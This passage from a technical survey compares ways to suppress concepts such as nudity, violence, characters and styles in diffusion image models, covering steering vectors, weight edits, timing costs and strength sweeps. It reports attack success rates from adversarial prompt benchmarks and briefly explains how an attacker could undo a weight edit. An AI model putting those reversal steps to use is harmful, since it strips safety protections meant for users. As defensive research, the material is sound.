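CASteer's times are for computing vectors on SDXL-Turbo with a single step. CASteer then applies those vectors at every step of the full SDXL model. SHIFT's vectors also transfer from FLUX.1 [schnell] to the slower FLUX.1 [dev], where they suppressed nudity better than vectors computed on FLUX.1 [dev] itself.

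SAeUron's training time covers every concept that its SAE can represent, so the method is better suited to removing a long list of concepts. Even then, CASteer could prepare vectors for more than 200 characters in the 28 hours that SAeUron's object SAE took to train, although the two teams used different models and graphics cards. The SAE does let an operator inspect a feature before suppressing it, for instance by checking which image patches activate it.

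Prompt pairs are quick to write but easy to get wrong, and Gaintseva and colleagues list CASteer's dependence on hand-picked prompts as a limitation. A list of concepts to retain requires more foresight, because someone has to guess which concepts are close to the target. SAeUron has a similar requirement that is easier to overlook. The examples without cats must include dogs for its score to exclude a feature that both animals share.

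## When steering can be written into the weights

Without its clipping, CASteer's rule multiplies every activation by the same matrix. For a steering vector $v$ of length one and a strength $\beta$,

$$a'=a-\beta\langle v,a\rangle v=(I-\beta vv^T)\,a .$$

A cross-attention layer also ends with a matrix multiplication. After blending the tokens' values into a vector $h$ for each patch, it computes its output as $a=W_Oh$, where $W_O$ is one more matrix of weights. Two matrix multiplications in a row can always be combined into one, so

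$$a'=(I-\beta vv^T)\,W_O\,h=W'h,\qquad W'=W_O-\beta\,v\,(v^TW_O).$$

The new matrix is the same size as $W_O$, so an operator can compute it once and store it in place of $W_O$. The model then runs at its original speed, as Gaintseva and colleagues point out. In this form, steering is a closed-form weight edit like UCE, except that UCE rewrites the matrices that produce keys and values.

Suppose $W_O$ has rows $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$, and $h=(1,2)$. The layer's output is then $(3,4)$. With $v=(1,0)$ and $\beta=2$, the edit reverses the signs in the first row of $W_O$, and the output becomes $(-3,4)$. CASteer would have produced the same reflection during generation. At $\beta=1$, the first row would become zero.

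The same method works for several concepts. If their steering vectors are perpendicular, the operator multiplies $W_O$ by $I-\beta\sum_i v_iv_i^T$, which is still a single matrix, so suppressing a hundred concepts takes no more time per image than suppressing one.

### What the merger requires

A steering vector can be merged into a weight matrix only if it is the same at every step, because the stored matrix doesn't change during a run. CASteer can do this on SDXL and SANA, where it reuses a distilled model's single-step vectors at every step. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has no such distilled version, and merging the separate vectors for its 50 steps would require 50 versions of every matrix.

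The layer must also end with a linear operation, because a projection can't be merged into weights that come before a nonlinear function. The CASteer paper adds that the final layer must have no bias (a constant vector added to the output), but *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general derivation that allows one. If the output is $W_Oh+b$ and the steering matrix is $A$, the steered output is $(AW_O)h+Ab$, so we only have to multiply the bias by $A$ as well.

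Clipped steering can't be merged into the weights, because any matrix $M$ satisfies $M(-a)=-Ma$ and the clipped rule doesn't. With $v=(1,0)$ and $\beta=2$, the rule turns $(3,4)$ into $(-3,4)$ but leaves $(-3,-4)$ unchanged, while a matrix that did the first would have to turn $(-3,-4)$ into $(3,-4)$. RASteer's clipping, SHIFT's classifier and SAeUron's threshold all prevent merging because they make the size of the correction a nonlinear function of the activation. An operator could add the gate to the network as a very small extra layer, but that would again be a separate part that someone could remove.

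### What giving up the gate costs

Gaintseva and colleagues ran CASteer with and without clipping on both models that allow the merger. The table gives their results on the I2P prompts at strength 2. The nudity row gives the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected, and the other rows give the percentage of images flagged as inappropriate for any reason.

| Test | Model | Unmodified | Without gate | With gate |
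|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | SDXL | 282 | 27 | 26 |
| Nudity | SANA | 91 | 9 | 2 |
| All inappropriate content | SDXL | 42.0% | 27.2% | 26.6% |
| All inappropriate content | SANA | 46.1% | 40.1% | 30.5% |

The gate makes little difference on SDXL, but on SANA, steering without it reduced inappropriate content less than half as much as steering with it. It did not reduce hate content at all, with 48.5 per cent of images flagged, against 48.1 per cent for the unmodified model. The difference between 9 and 2 nudity detections could partly be chance, but the overall percentages are based on thousands of images.

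CASteer uses one averaged vector for all these harms. Many activations may have a negative dot product with that vector, and an ungated reflection would push them towards the harm. This could explain the loss on SANA, but not why SDXL has no such loss.

The gate made almost no difference to the removal of a named character. The CLIP score for Snoopy on SDXL was 48.7 without the gate and 48.6 with it, and on SANA it was 48.2 either way. With or without the gate, FID on COCO captions stayed within one point of the unmodified model's on both models. An operator therefore loses very little by merging to remove a cartoon character, but should test the ungated version first when removing a broad category of harm.

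The edit doesn't always have to cover every layer. Steering only the last 36 cross-attention layers of SDXL still removed Van Gogh's style, and it changed pictures in other painters' styles less than steering every layer did, with an average perceptual distance of 0.12 instead of 0.19. Steering only those layers worked badly for Snoopy, whose CLIP score fell only to 57.2.

### Choosing a better matrix

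An operator could also merge matrices other than CASteer's projection. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva and colleagues consider every affine map, meaning any matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector. They build on LEACE, an earlier formula by Belrose and colleagues for removing a concept from a network's activations. Of the affine maps that leave zero covariance between the activations and a label for the concept, LEACE gives the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. Zero covariance means that a linear predictor of the label can do no better than a constant guess.

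For a single concept, and provided that the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

$$a'=a-\beta\,\frac{v^T\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}{v^T\Sigma^{-1}v}\,v ,$$

with $\beta=1$ for erasure. Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $v$ is still the difference between the means with and without the concept. LEACE therefore subtracts the same direction as CASteer but measures the amount of the concept differently. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.

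Suppose that $v$ points along $(1,1)$, the average activation is zero, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 9 and 1. At strength 1, both rules turn an activation of $(2,2)$, which lies entirely along the concept's direction, into $(0,0)$. An activation of $(3,0)$ could easily come from something other than the concept, because the first coordinate often takes such values. Plain projection turns it into $(1.5,-1.5)$, while LEACE turns it into $(2.7,-0.3)$.

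If the average is zero and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the two rules are the same. Plain projection therefore erases a concept with the least disturbance only when the activations are standardised.

The theory also implies that CASteer's default strength of 2 reverses the sign of the covariance with the concept instead of removing it, so a linear classifier could still detect the concept by inverting its score. *MidSteer* classifies this as switching two concepts rather than erasing one. When Gaintseva and colleagues used a reflection to turn horses into motorcycles on SDXL, it also turned motorcycles into horses. On prompts for motorcycles, the CLIP score for "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9, while the score for "horse" rose from 51.8 to 68.3.

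Their own formula switches the source concept to the destination concept, but not the reverse. It measures how much of the source concept an activation contains, subtracts that amount and adds a matching amount of the destination concept. With this formula, the score for "motorcycle" on motorcycle prompts stayed at 70.7. Because the formula is affine and needs no gate to prevent the reverse switch, an operator can merge it into the weights. Without a destination concept, it reduces to LEACE.

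They also compared LEACE with plain projection for erasure on SDXL, both at strength 2. Both removed the target about equally well, with CLIP scores within 1.3 points of each other. The table shows how much each method changed pictures of other subjects, measured by FID against the unmodified model's images.

| Erased | Retained | Plain projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | Mickey Mouse | 90.5 | 48.2 |
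| Snoopy | Legislator | 31.7 | 36.4 |
| Chihuahua | Dog | 155.5 | 61.1 |
| Horse | Cow | 79.8 | 33.1 |
| Horse | Legislator | 30.3 | 34.1 |

LEACE protects closely related concepts much better but changes pictures of legislators slightly more. Its advantage is clear but its size is uncertain, because the CASteer paper reports an FID of only 69.0 for Mickey Mouse with the same model and strength, which is still clearly worse than LEACE's result.

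Unlike RASteer, LEACE needs no list of retained concepts, but it does need an estimate of $\Sigma$. Gaintseva and colleagues computed this from 50,000 general prompts, which took less than 15 minutes for SANA and is needed only once per model. Each new concept then takes about a minute. Their image experiments cover objects, characters and violence but not nudity, so it remains unclear whether LEACE could make up for the missing gate on SANA.

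### Training a block to reproduce the correction

A whole block of the denoiser can learn a gate, which a single matrix can't contain, because the block has nonlinear operations. *Concept Acupuncturist*, by Xiahou and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder to work out what a block should output, trains the block to produce that, and then discards the autoencoder.

The method starts with four publicly available SAEs, each trained on a different cross-attention block of SDXL-Turbo. Each block is a stack of layers, not a single attention layer. The method scores features the same way SAeUron does, selects the block with the highest-scoring feature, and keeps every feature in that block that scores at least a fifth as high. This gives two features for nudity and eight for churches, probably because a church has many distinct parts, such as spires and walls.

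If $x$ is the selected block's input, its output is $x+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the update that the block contributes. The SAE encodes $\Delta$ as features $z$. The method multiplies the selected features by negative factors, which gives $z'$, and decodes the result to obtain the training target:

$$y=x+W_{\text{dec}}\,z'+b .$$

For prompts without the concept, the target is simply the block's original output. Let $D_c$ and $D_{\neg c}$ be the input–target pairs for prompts with and without the concept, and let $f_\theta$ be the block with trainable weights $\theta$. Training minimises

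$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\|f_\theta(x)-y\|^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_{\neg c}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\neg c}}\|f_\theta(x)-y\|^2 .$$

The first sum fits the block to the correction, and the second preserves the block's other behaviour. The weight $\lambda$ needs tuning for each kind of concept.

SAeUron adds back the part of the activation that its SAE fails to represent, but the equation for the target $y$ leaves it out. The block may therefore learn some of the SAE's errors along with the correction, although only from prompts that contain the concept.

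Most of the time saved comes from storing the block's inputs and targets in advance. Ordinary fine-tuning runs the denoiser through any earlier steps and up to the block every time it uses an example. Xiahou and colleagues run each prompt once, record what enters the block, and then train the block on its own. Building this dataset from 50 prompts took 14 seconds. A hundred passes over 50 samples then took 670 seconds on one A800 graphics card, compared with 1,250 seconds when training started from the prompts each time. Lower-precision arithmetic reduced each pass from 6.7 to 1.34 seconds, or 134 seconds for a hundred passes.

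These times exclude training the SAEs. That is reasonable for SDXL-Turbo, which already has suitable ones, and for Stable Diffusion 1.4, where Xiahou and colleagues used SAeUron's. For a model without suitable SAEs, an operator would have to train them first.

The edited block is the same size as the original and adds no work during generation. Blocks edited for different concepts can also go into one model. Nudity and Van Gogh's style belong to different blocks, and combining the two edits left both removal rates practically unchanged, although FID rose by 16 and 9 points. Churches and parachutes share a block, so removing the second concept required further training of the block already edited for the first. This lowered the removal rate for churches from 80 to 64 per cent.

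### Reversible or hard to remove

Wu and colleagues list fixed weights and reversible edits among RASteer's advantages. These matter most to a service with many kinds of user. With a separate module, one copy of the model could serve a children's app with nudity suppression on and a medical publisher with it off. If customers could choose which of ten concepts to suppress, editing the weights would require up to 1,024 versions of the model. A separate module also lets the operator lower the strength or add a gate, without changing the model, if suppressing horses turns out to damage images of cows.

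An operator who keeps the original weights can always undo a mistaken edit. For a merged projection, making a new version takes only one matrix multiplication per layer. But once the steering is in the weights, the operator can no longer choose it separately for each request or use a gate that depends on the activations.

Editing the weights makes the most sense when they will be released publicly, because users can leave out a separate safety module. A developer might even do this by accident, by loading the weights into software that doesn't include the module. An edited checkpoint suppresses the concept by default in every application that uses it. Editing also avoids extra computation per image, which can make up for the one-time work of the edit if the model generates enough images.

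A projection merged into the model's weights computes exactly what it computes as a separate module, apart from rounding. Merging therefore can't make the suppression more thorough, which weakens the objection by Xiahou and colleagues that a module leaves the concept encoded in the weights. Merging only changes how much work it takes to undo the suppression.

Undoing the edit can take little work. A reflection is its own inverse, so multiplying the edited matrix by $I-2vv^T$ a second time restores the original. An attacker could estimate $v$ by running pairs of prompts through the public distilled model. This fails at strength 1 because the edited matrix no longer contains the component the projection removed, but further training could put something similar back. Concept Acupuncturist changes about 14 per cent of the denoiser's parameters, all in one block, and copying that block from the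 original model would undo the edit completely.

An attacker doesn't need any of these techniques for SDXL-Turbo, because its original weights are already public. Xiahou and colleagues accept that users can alter released weights, and their threat model doesn't hold the provider responsible for the consequences. They claim only that an attacker has to change the weights instead of leaving out a module. Against a determined attacker, an edit therefore helps most when the provider makes it before the first release and never publishes the original weights.

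## Timing measurements

Running the denoiser usually takes up most of the generation time, so counting its evaluations gives a first estimate of a method's overhead. Ordinary guidance takes two evaluations per step. The table shows how many evaluations each method needs on a guided model.

| Method | Evaluations per step | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 2 | None |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 3 | None |
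| SEGA | 2, plus 1 per concept | None |
| SAFREE | 2 | One projection per prompt; features under a second embedding at each step |
| TraSCE | 3 | A gradient through two of the three evaluations |
| Concept Steerers | 2 | An SAE applied to the text |
| CASteer with its gate, SHIFT | No change | A few vector operations in each steered layer |
| SAeUron | No change | An SAE applied to one block's output at each step |
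| Edited weights | No change | None |

TraSCE backpropagates its gradient through the predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt. A backward pass that only has to reach the latent takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so each TraSCE step takes about as much arithmetic as five forward passes, 2.5 times as much as a step of negative prompting.

### Stable Diffusion 1.4

Jain and colleagues timed several methods on one A100 graphics card, with 50 steps per image. Kim and Ghadiyaram made a similar comparison on one L40S, using 150 of the P4D prompts. The table gives seconds per image, with each time as a multiple of its baseline in brackets.

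| Method | A100 | L40S |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.45 | 3.02 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 6.81 (1.25) | 8.59 (2.84) |
| SAFREE | 6.90 (1.27) | 4.24 (1.40) |
| TraSCE without its gradient step | 6.80 (1.25) | – |
| TraSCE | 14.29 (2.62) | 15.62 (5.17) |
| Concept Steerers | – | 3.16 (1.05) |

On the A100, Safe Latent Diffusion and TraSCE without its gradient step took almost exactly the same time, as expected, since each uses three evaluations. But both took only 1.25 times as long as the baseline, rather than the 1.5 times expected from the number of evaluations. Batching probably explains much of the difference. If two evaluations running in parallel don't fully occupy the card, a third can use some of the spare capacity. Work done once per image, such as decoding the latent, also lowers the ratio.

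The count underestimates the time the gradient takes, which should have added about 5.5 seconds but added 7.5. The card has to store every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass uses them, and moving that data takes time. TraSCE's overall ratio of 2.62 is close to the predicted 2.5 only because this underestimate nearly cancels the earlier overestimate.

Kim and colleagues report an overhead of 1.5 times in both time and memory for Safe Latent Diffusion and SEGA, which they attribute to the additional guidance term. This figure equals the ratio of three evaluations to two, but an implementation is unlikely to reach it in both time and memory. If the sampler runs the evaluations one after another, time rises by up to half but peak memory barely changes. If it runs them together, only the memory for activations rises by half, because the evaluations share the same weights. For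 example, with 2 GB of weights and 1 GB of activations per evaluation, peak memory would rise from 4 GB to 5 GB, or 1.25 times.

The figure of 1.5 may still be the better estimate for a busy server, which can use its GPU's full capacity by processing several users' images together. That leaves no spare capacity for a third evaluation, so tests that generate one image at a time would underestimate the overhead. TraSCE has a further disadvantage on such a server because the results it stores for the backward pass take up memory that could otherwise hold more images.

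### Why the two comparisons disagree

TraSCE took about the same time on both cards, 14.29 and 15.62 seconds. The ratio of its time to the baseline's doubled mainly because the baseline was much faster in Kim and Ghadiyaram's test. They ran each competing method from its public code, and these programs can differ in numerical precision, batching and efficiency. If the baseline uses 16-bit numbers and a competing method uses 32-bit ones, the ratio reflects that difference as well as the method's own speed.

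The result for Safe Latent Diffusion supports the same conclusion. Going from two evaluations to three can't by itself make a run 2.84 times as long, and on the A100 the method was slightly faster than SAFREE instead of taking twice as long. Kim and Ghadiyaram's statement that Concept Steerers is about five times as fast as TraSCE is therefore accurate for the code they ran. Using Jain and colleagues' ratio for TraSCE, Concept Steerers would be about 2.5 times as fast as TraSCE.

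Concept Steerers added 0.14 seconds per image. Its SAE uses fewer than a billion operations to process a prompt, which a modern graphics card can do in under a millisecond. Most of the added time is therefore probably software overhead, such as re-encoding the concept's name for each image instead of storing the steering direction.

### FLUX and SDXL-Turbo

On FLUX.1-dev, TraSCE raised the time per image from 29.62 to 47.58 seconds on one H100, an increase of 61 per cent. The increase on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 162 per cent. Based on the number of denoiser evaluations, the increase should be larger on FLUX.1-dev, because that model normally needs only one evaluation per step and TraSCE should multiply the denoiser's work by about five.

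A large amount of fixed time could reconcile the two. If the denoiser takes $d$ seconds in the baseline and everything else takes $f$, then

$$f+d=29.62,\qquad f+5d=47.58,$$

which gives $d=4.5$ and $f=25.1$. On this reading, most of the baseline was not denoising at all. Moving the weights of a 12-billion-parameter model into the card's memory could account for some of it. If the baseline already used two evaluations per step, the fixed time would still be about 18 seconds. A service that keeps the model loaded would avoid much of this fixed time, and TraSCE could then slow it down by far more than 61 per cent.

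Xiahou and colleagues report that unmodified SDXL-Turbo takes 0.6848 seconds to generate a four-step image. SAFREE adds 14.4 per cent to that time, SAeUron 73.3 per cent and TraSCE 125.8 per cent. TraSCE's increase is again well below the increase expected from the count for a model that runs without guidance. With so few steps, text encoding and decoding take up a larger share of the run, and they don't slow down when the denoiser does more work.

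TraSCE added 0.86 seconds to an SDXL-Turbo image and 8.84 seconds to one from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Extra work at every step adds less time when there are fewer steps, while a fixed addition per image stays the same. The 0.14 seconds that Concept Steerers added on the L40S would be about 20 per cent of SDXL-Turbo's time, but less than 5 per cent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's.

SAeUron's 73.3 per cent slowdown is surprisingly high. According to Xiahou and colleagues' figures, its SAE has at most about 2 per cent as many parameters as the denoiser, and it runs once per step. The SAE's arithmetic alone is unlikely to cause such a slowdown, so more efficient code could probably remove much of it.

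Estimates for CASteer and SHIFT need the same caution, because SAeUron's timing shows that a method can take much longer than its number of operations would suggest. CASteer's gated rule needs one dot product and one subtraction for each patch. In a layer with 1,280 numbers per patch, these take less than 0.2 per cent as many multiplications as the layer's output matrix. Gaintseva and colleagues claim zero overhead only for the merged version of CASteer. Konovalova and colleagues describe SHIFT as lightweight, which is consistent with its few operations per layer.

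Xiahou and colleagues also timed four versions of SDXL-Turbo with edited weights, including ESD and UCE. The edited versions took between 0.6768 and 0.6864 seconds, within about 1.2 per cent of the original model's time. These differences are probably measurement noise, but SAFREE's 14.4 per cent difference is well above that level.

### Preparation time

Preparation happens once, while overhead is added to every image, so the two should be reported separately. CASteer takes 7 minutes to prepare for a character (50 prompt pairs) and 28 minutes for nudity. At $4 an hour for a graphics card, these cost about $0.47 and $1.87. Spread over a million images, the 7 minutes come to less than half a millisecond each.

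Both CASteer times work out to about 4 seconds per generated image, even though SDXL-Turbo uses only one step here. Xiahou and colleagues' four-step images took 0.68 seconds each. Unless Gaintseva and colleagues timed CASteer on a much slower card, recording and averaging the activations probably takes longer than generating the images.

SHIFT's prompt pairs for an object or style require only 40 runs of a four-step model. At the other extreme, training SAeUron's SAEs would cost about $112 for objects and $236 for styles at the same hourly rate, although each SAE covers many concepts. Kim and Ghadiyaram's single training run used 400 million tokens.

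### From seconds to dollars

Xiahou and colleagues estimate that inference-time suppression adds $110 to $960 per million SDXL-Turbo images. They assume $4 per hour, based on the price of renting an A100. At that rate, an unmodified image costs

$$0.6848\times\frac{\$4}{3600}=\$0.00076,$$

or $761 per million. Multiplying this by each method's percentage gives the additional amounts:

| Method | Extra seconds per image | Extra dollars per million images | Images before a weight edit is cheaper |
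|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 0.099 | 110 | 6,800 |
| SAeUron | 0.502 | 558 | 1,335 |
| TraSCE | 0.861 | 957 | 780 |

The same methods cost much more to run on slower models. At $4 an hour, TraSCE's 8.84 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 come to about $9,800 per million images, and SAFREE's 1.45 seconds to about $1,600. The 17.96 seconds that TraSCE adds on FLUX.1-dev would come to about $20,000 at the same rate, and more at the higher price of an H100.

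All of these timings come from researchers' own tests, and the dollar amounts are calculations, not bills from a live service. They assume that the card is always busy and that every extra second costs money. A service with idle cards could absorb some of the overhead at no extra cost, although its users would still wait longer. A service already at capacity might need more cards.

### When a weight edit is cheaper

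The last column of the table compares each method with Concept Acupuncturist, Xiahou and colleagues' weight edit, which takes 670.3 seconds. The break-even point is the editing time divided by the extra time per image. For SAFREE, this is

$$\frac{670.3}{0.144\times0.6848}\approx6{,}800 .$$

The hourly price cancels out if the edit and the image generation run on comparable hardware. Xiahou and colleagues ran the edit on an A800, which is very similar to the A100.

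By this measure, even a small service would soon save money by editing. A site that generates 10,000 images a day would pass the break-even point for SAFREE in about 16 hours and for TraSCE in under two hours. Including the 14 seconds needed to prepare the training data raises the break-even points by 2 per cent. With lower-precision training, the edit and data preparation together take 148 seconds, and the break-even points fall to about 1,500 images for SAFREE, 295 for SAeUron and 170 for TraSCE.

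These figures assume that the first edit works, but Xiahou and colleagues chose a different suppression factor for each concept after trying values from −3 to −10. Eight full edits would raise the threshold to about 54,000 images for SAFREE and about 6,200 for TraSCE. An inference-time method also needs test images for each setting, but not a new edit before each test.

The number of concepts also affects the comparison. A hundred separate edits at 670 seconds each would take almost 19 hours and cost about $74 in computing. That is still less than the $110 that SAFREE adds per million images, if its overhead stays the same for a longer list. The inference-time overhead of a method like SEGA would grow with the list.

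These sums also leave out staff time. An hour of an engineer's time spent checking an edited model probably costs more than the $0.74 of computing that produced it. For a service that generates few images or changes its list of concepts every day, the convenience of an inference-time method could therefore outweigh its computing cost. The break-even calculation also assumes that both methods suppress the concept equally well.

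### Reducing the overhead

For future work, Jain and colleagues suggest approximating TraSCE's gradient, using it at only some steps, or activating the method only when a detector finds a risk. In their timings, the gradient adds about 0.15 seconds per step on the A100, so using it in only 10 of the 50 steps would reduce the total from 14.29 to about 8.3 seconds. Measuring how many more attacks would then succeed would require a new test.

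TraSCE's existing gate saves no time, because the sampler runs the backward pass even when the gate makes the step tiny. The gap between the two predictions is available before that pass begins, so the sampler could skip the pass whenever the gap is large. Going by the gaps that Jain and colleagues measured, a cut-off at 1.0 would skip 90 per cent of the backward passes for harmless prompts and 61 per cent for adversarial ones, cutting the average time to about 7.5 and 9.7 seconds respectively. But in the nudity setting the gradient step is strongest at a gap of about 1.0, so a safe cut-off would have to be higher and would save less time.

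Jain and colleagues tested a hard threshold for a different purpose. Their sampler used ordinary guidance when the gap was large and the repaired negative-prompt rule when it was small. The results were sensitive to the threshold, and the balance between robustness and image quality was worse than with the smooth gate. This switch wouldn't remove the third evaluation either, because ordinary guidance uses the empty prompt's prediction and measuring the gap requires the negative prompt's prediction.

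Safe Latent Diffusion similarly has to compute the third prediction even during the warm-up, because its momentum builds up in those steps. Only the Weak preset, which has no momentum, could skip it. Skipping it for 15 of 50 steps would save about 0.4 seconds on the A100.

A detector that runs before generation could save much more. If it took 0.01 seconds and flagged 5 per cent of requests, TraSCE's average time on the A100 would be

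$$5.45+0.01+0.05\times8.84\approx5.90\text{ seconds}.$$

If TraSCE ran only when a detector flagged the prompt, it would never act on prompts the detector missed. A detector like SafeRedir's, which keeps checking during the run, could activate TraSCE partway through, but the unwanted content may already have started to form by then.

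## Strength sweeps: how results change with the settings

The break-even figures above assume that two methods suppress a concept equally well, but how well each one does so depends on its strength setting. A strength sweep repeats one test at several settings to show how removal and preservation change together. If both change gradually, an operator can pick a compromise, and a small error in the setting does little harm. If a small change in the setting makes a large difference, a value that works in one test may fail in the next. Even a method whose results change gradually can require tuning, because the best setting may shift when the concept or the model changes.

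### Guidance scale and the Safe Latent Diffusion presets

The obvious way to strengthen a negative prompt is to raise the guidance scale. Jain and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts, and it made things worse. Going from a scale of 7.5 to 20 raised the attack success rate from 17.89 to 57.89 per cent on the long prompts (K77), from 28.42 to 49.47 on the medium ones and from 34.74 to 42.11 on the short ones (K16). FID on COCO captions rose from 18.33 to 25.33. (The results for this test label the long and short prompts the other way round from the paper's main results, which the figures here follow.)

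Vanishing guidance explains why a larger scale doesn't help, but not why it does harm. Suppose the prompt's direction contains $a$ copies of the concept's direction, along with other content. After negative prompting at scale $s$, the guided prediction contains

$$sa-(s-1)=1+s(a-1)$$

copies. For a prompt with $a=0.9$, that is 0.25 copies at a scale of 7.5 and −1 at a scale of 20, so the larger scale suppresses the concept better. For a prompt with $a=1.1$, it is 1.75 copies at 7.5 and 3 at 20. A larger scale therefore backfires when a prompt evokes nudity more strongly than the negative prompt does, and many adversarial prompts may do so. With only two scales tested, the best value could lie anywhere between them or below 7.5.

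Safe Latent Diffusion gives a more useful sweep because its presets form a series. The table shows Jain and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with attack success rates as percentages.

| Setting | K77 | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Violence | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 85.26 | 95.70 | 98.70 | 99.6 | 16.71 | 0.304 |
| Medium | 92.63 | 65.70 | 68.21 | 97.2 | 21.17 | 0.298 |
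| Strong | 56.84 | 61.30 | 49.01 | 80.4 | 24.40 | 0.291 |
| Max | 23.16 | 52.10 | 35.76 | 40.4 | 28.75 | 0.284 |
| Plain negative prompt | 17.89 | 44.44 | 24.00 | 94.8 | 18.33 | 0.301 |

The trade-off between attack success rate and FID is fairly smooth. On K77, the attack success rate falls by about 11 points per added point of FID from Medium to Strong, and by about 8 points per added point from Strong to Max. On MMA-Diffusion, it falls much less, by a total of 13.6 points from Medium to Max.

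For nudity it is also a poor trade-off, since the plain negative prompt beats every preset on all three sets of prompts and has a lower FID. For violence, though, Max stops more than half of the attacks, while the negative prompt stops almost none. The sweep can't show which setting is responsible, because each preset changes several at once. The size of the FID penalty is also uncertain, since Schramowski and colleagues measured a rise of only 4.3 points at Max, compared with 12 here.

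### TraSCE's strength, bandwidth and gate

TraSCE's gradient step has two settings, the strength $\lambda$ and the bandwidth $\sigma$. Jain and colleagues chose a pair for each task using a small set of prompts kept separate from the benchmarks. They explain that nudity needs strong steering over a wide range of gaps, while styles and objects are easier to suppress, so a smaller $\lambda$ and a narrower $\sigma$ limit the side effects.

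The two numbers interact more than this explanation suggests. If the derivative matrix in the gradient stays the same, the length of the step at a gap of $\delta$ is proportional to

$$\frac{\lambda\,\delta}{\sigma^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Because the formula divides by $\sigma^2$, narrowing the gate also strengthens the push wherever the gate is open. The table applies this formula to the published settings for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

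| Task | $\lambda$ | $\sigma^2$ | Step at gap 0.25 | Step at gap 0.5 | Step at gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1.5 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Violence | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Objects | 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Artistic styles | 1 | 0.125 | 1.56 | 1.47 | 0.15 |

The setting for styles has a smaller $\lambda$ than the setting for nudity, but it moves the latent more than four times as far at a gap of 0.25 and about a sixth as far at a gap of 1. The narrow bandwidth protects pictures with large gaps, but anyone who changes $\sigma$ has to choose $\lambda$ again.

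In their sweep, Jain and colleagues found that a larger $\lambda$ lowered the attack success rate and left FID mostly stable until $\lambda$ became very large. The bandwidth determined how strongly the results responded. They conclude that performance doesn't depend on the precise setting. That may be right for small adjustments on one model, but for nudity on FLUX.1-dev they used $\lambda=10$ instead of 1.5, with the same bandwidth. The larger value worked well there, raising FID by just one point. FLUX has a different latent and its network predicts a different quantity, so the gradient has a different size and values of $\lambda$ can't be compared directly across models. Anyone moving TraSCE to a third model would have to run a new sweep.

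They also tested a range of thresholds for the hard gate, which switches between ordinary guidance and the repaired negative-prompt rule at a fixed gap. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three Ring-A-Bell sets. Its last two rows come from the test of TraSCE's components.

| Gate | Average attack success rate | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, threshold 0.5 | 14.0% | 19.64 | 0.298 |
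| Hard, threshold 1.0 | 10.9% | 18.54 | 0.298 |
| Hard, threshold 1.5 | 6.7% | 16.51 | 0.296 |
| Hard, threshold 3.0 | 0.4% | 25.18 | 0.265 |
| Repaired rule at every step | 8.8% | 18.59 | – |
| Smooth gate with gradient step | 1.8% | 17.41 | 0.299 |

The results are sensitive to the threshold. Both measures improve as it rises to 1.5, where FID is slightly below the unmodified model's 16.71. Doubling it to 3.0 stops nearly all attacks but badly damages the images.

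Jain and colleagues attribute this damage at large thresholds to the defence activating broadly, but that can't be the whole cause. A threshold above every gap would apply the repaired rule at every step, and that version had an FID of only 18.59. The switching itself is a more plausible cause, since a run whose gap hovers around the threshold would jump back and forth between two quite different rules, a problem they also mention.

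The comparison with the smooth gate isn't quite fair, because the smooth gate controls a gradient step that more than doubles the time per image, while the hard gate has no gradient step. The sweep also tests no thresholds between 1.5 and 3.0, and a threshold of 2 might do well on both measures. The sweep does show that a hard threshold needs careful tuning, but a fair test of smoothness would use both gates with the same intervention.

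### How much to subtract from an activation

Gaintseva and colleagues compared constant with proportional subtraction on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also tried a weaker constant and measured the side effects on images of Mickey Mouse. The first three columns of results in the table come from suppressing Snoopy and the last from suppressing nudity, all without a gate.

| Amount subtracted | Snoopy, CLIP score | Mickey, CLIP score | Mickey, FID | COCO FID |
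|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.5 | 74.7 | – | 14.04 |
| Constant, 1 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 51.5 | 14.07 |
| Constant, 2 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 141.1 | 55.34 |
| In proportion to the dot product, $\beta=2$ | 45.8 | 70.4 | 93.0 | 13.28 |

At a constant of 2, Snoopy is still easy to recognise, yet the pictures of Mickey have changed more than they do under proportional steering. A larger constant would add to that damage. For example, if a patch of Snoopy's face has a component of 20 along the steering vector and a patch of lawn has a component of 1, subtracting 2 from each leaves 18 in the face and pushes the lawn to −1. Proportional steering at $\beta=1$ would bring both to zero. Adding the gate to the constant version barely helped, with a COCO FID of 55.21.

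Proportional steering uses a single multiplier in place of an amount that varies from patch to patch. Gaintseva and colleagues swept that multiplier from 1 to 4. The first two columns of results give the FID on COCO captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity suppressed. The remaining columns give the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found in images from the I2P prompts.

| $\beta$ | SD 1.4 FID, gate | SD 1.4 FID, no gate | SDXL nudity, gate | SDXL nudity, no gate | SANA nudity, gate | SANA nudity, no gate |
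|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmodified) | 14.04 | 14.04 | 282 | 282 | 91 | 91 |
| 1 | 13.69 | 13.87 | 89 | 86 | 17 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 13.42 | 13.54 | 49 | 51 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 13.02 | 13.28 | 26 | 27 | 2 | 9 |
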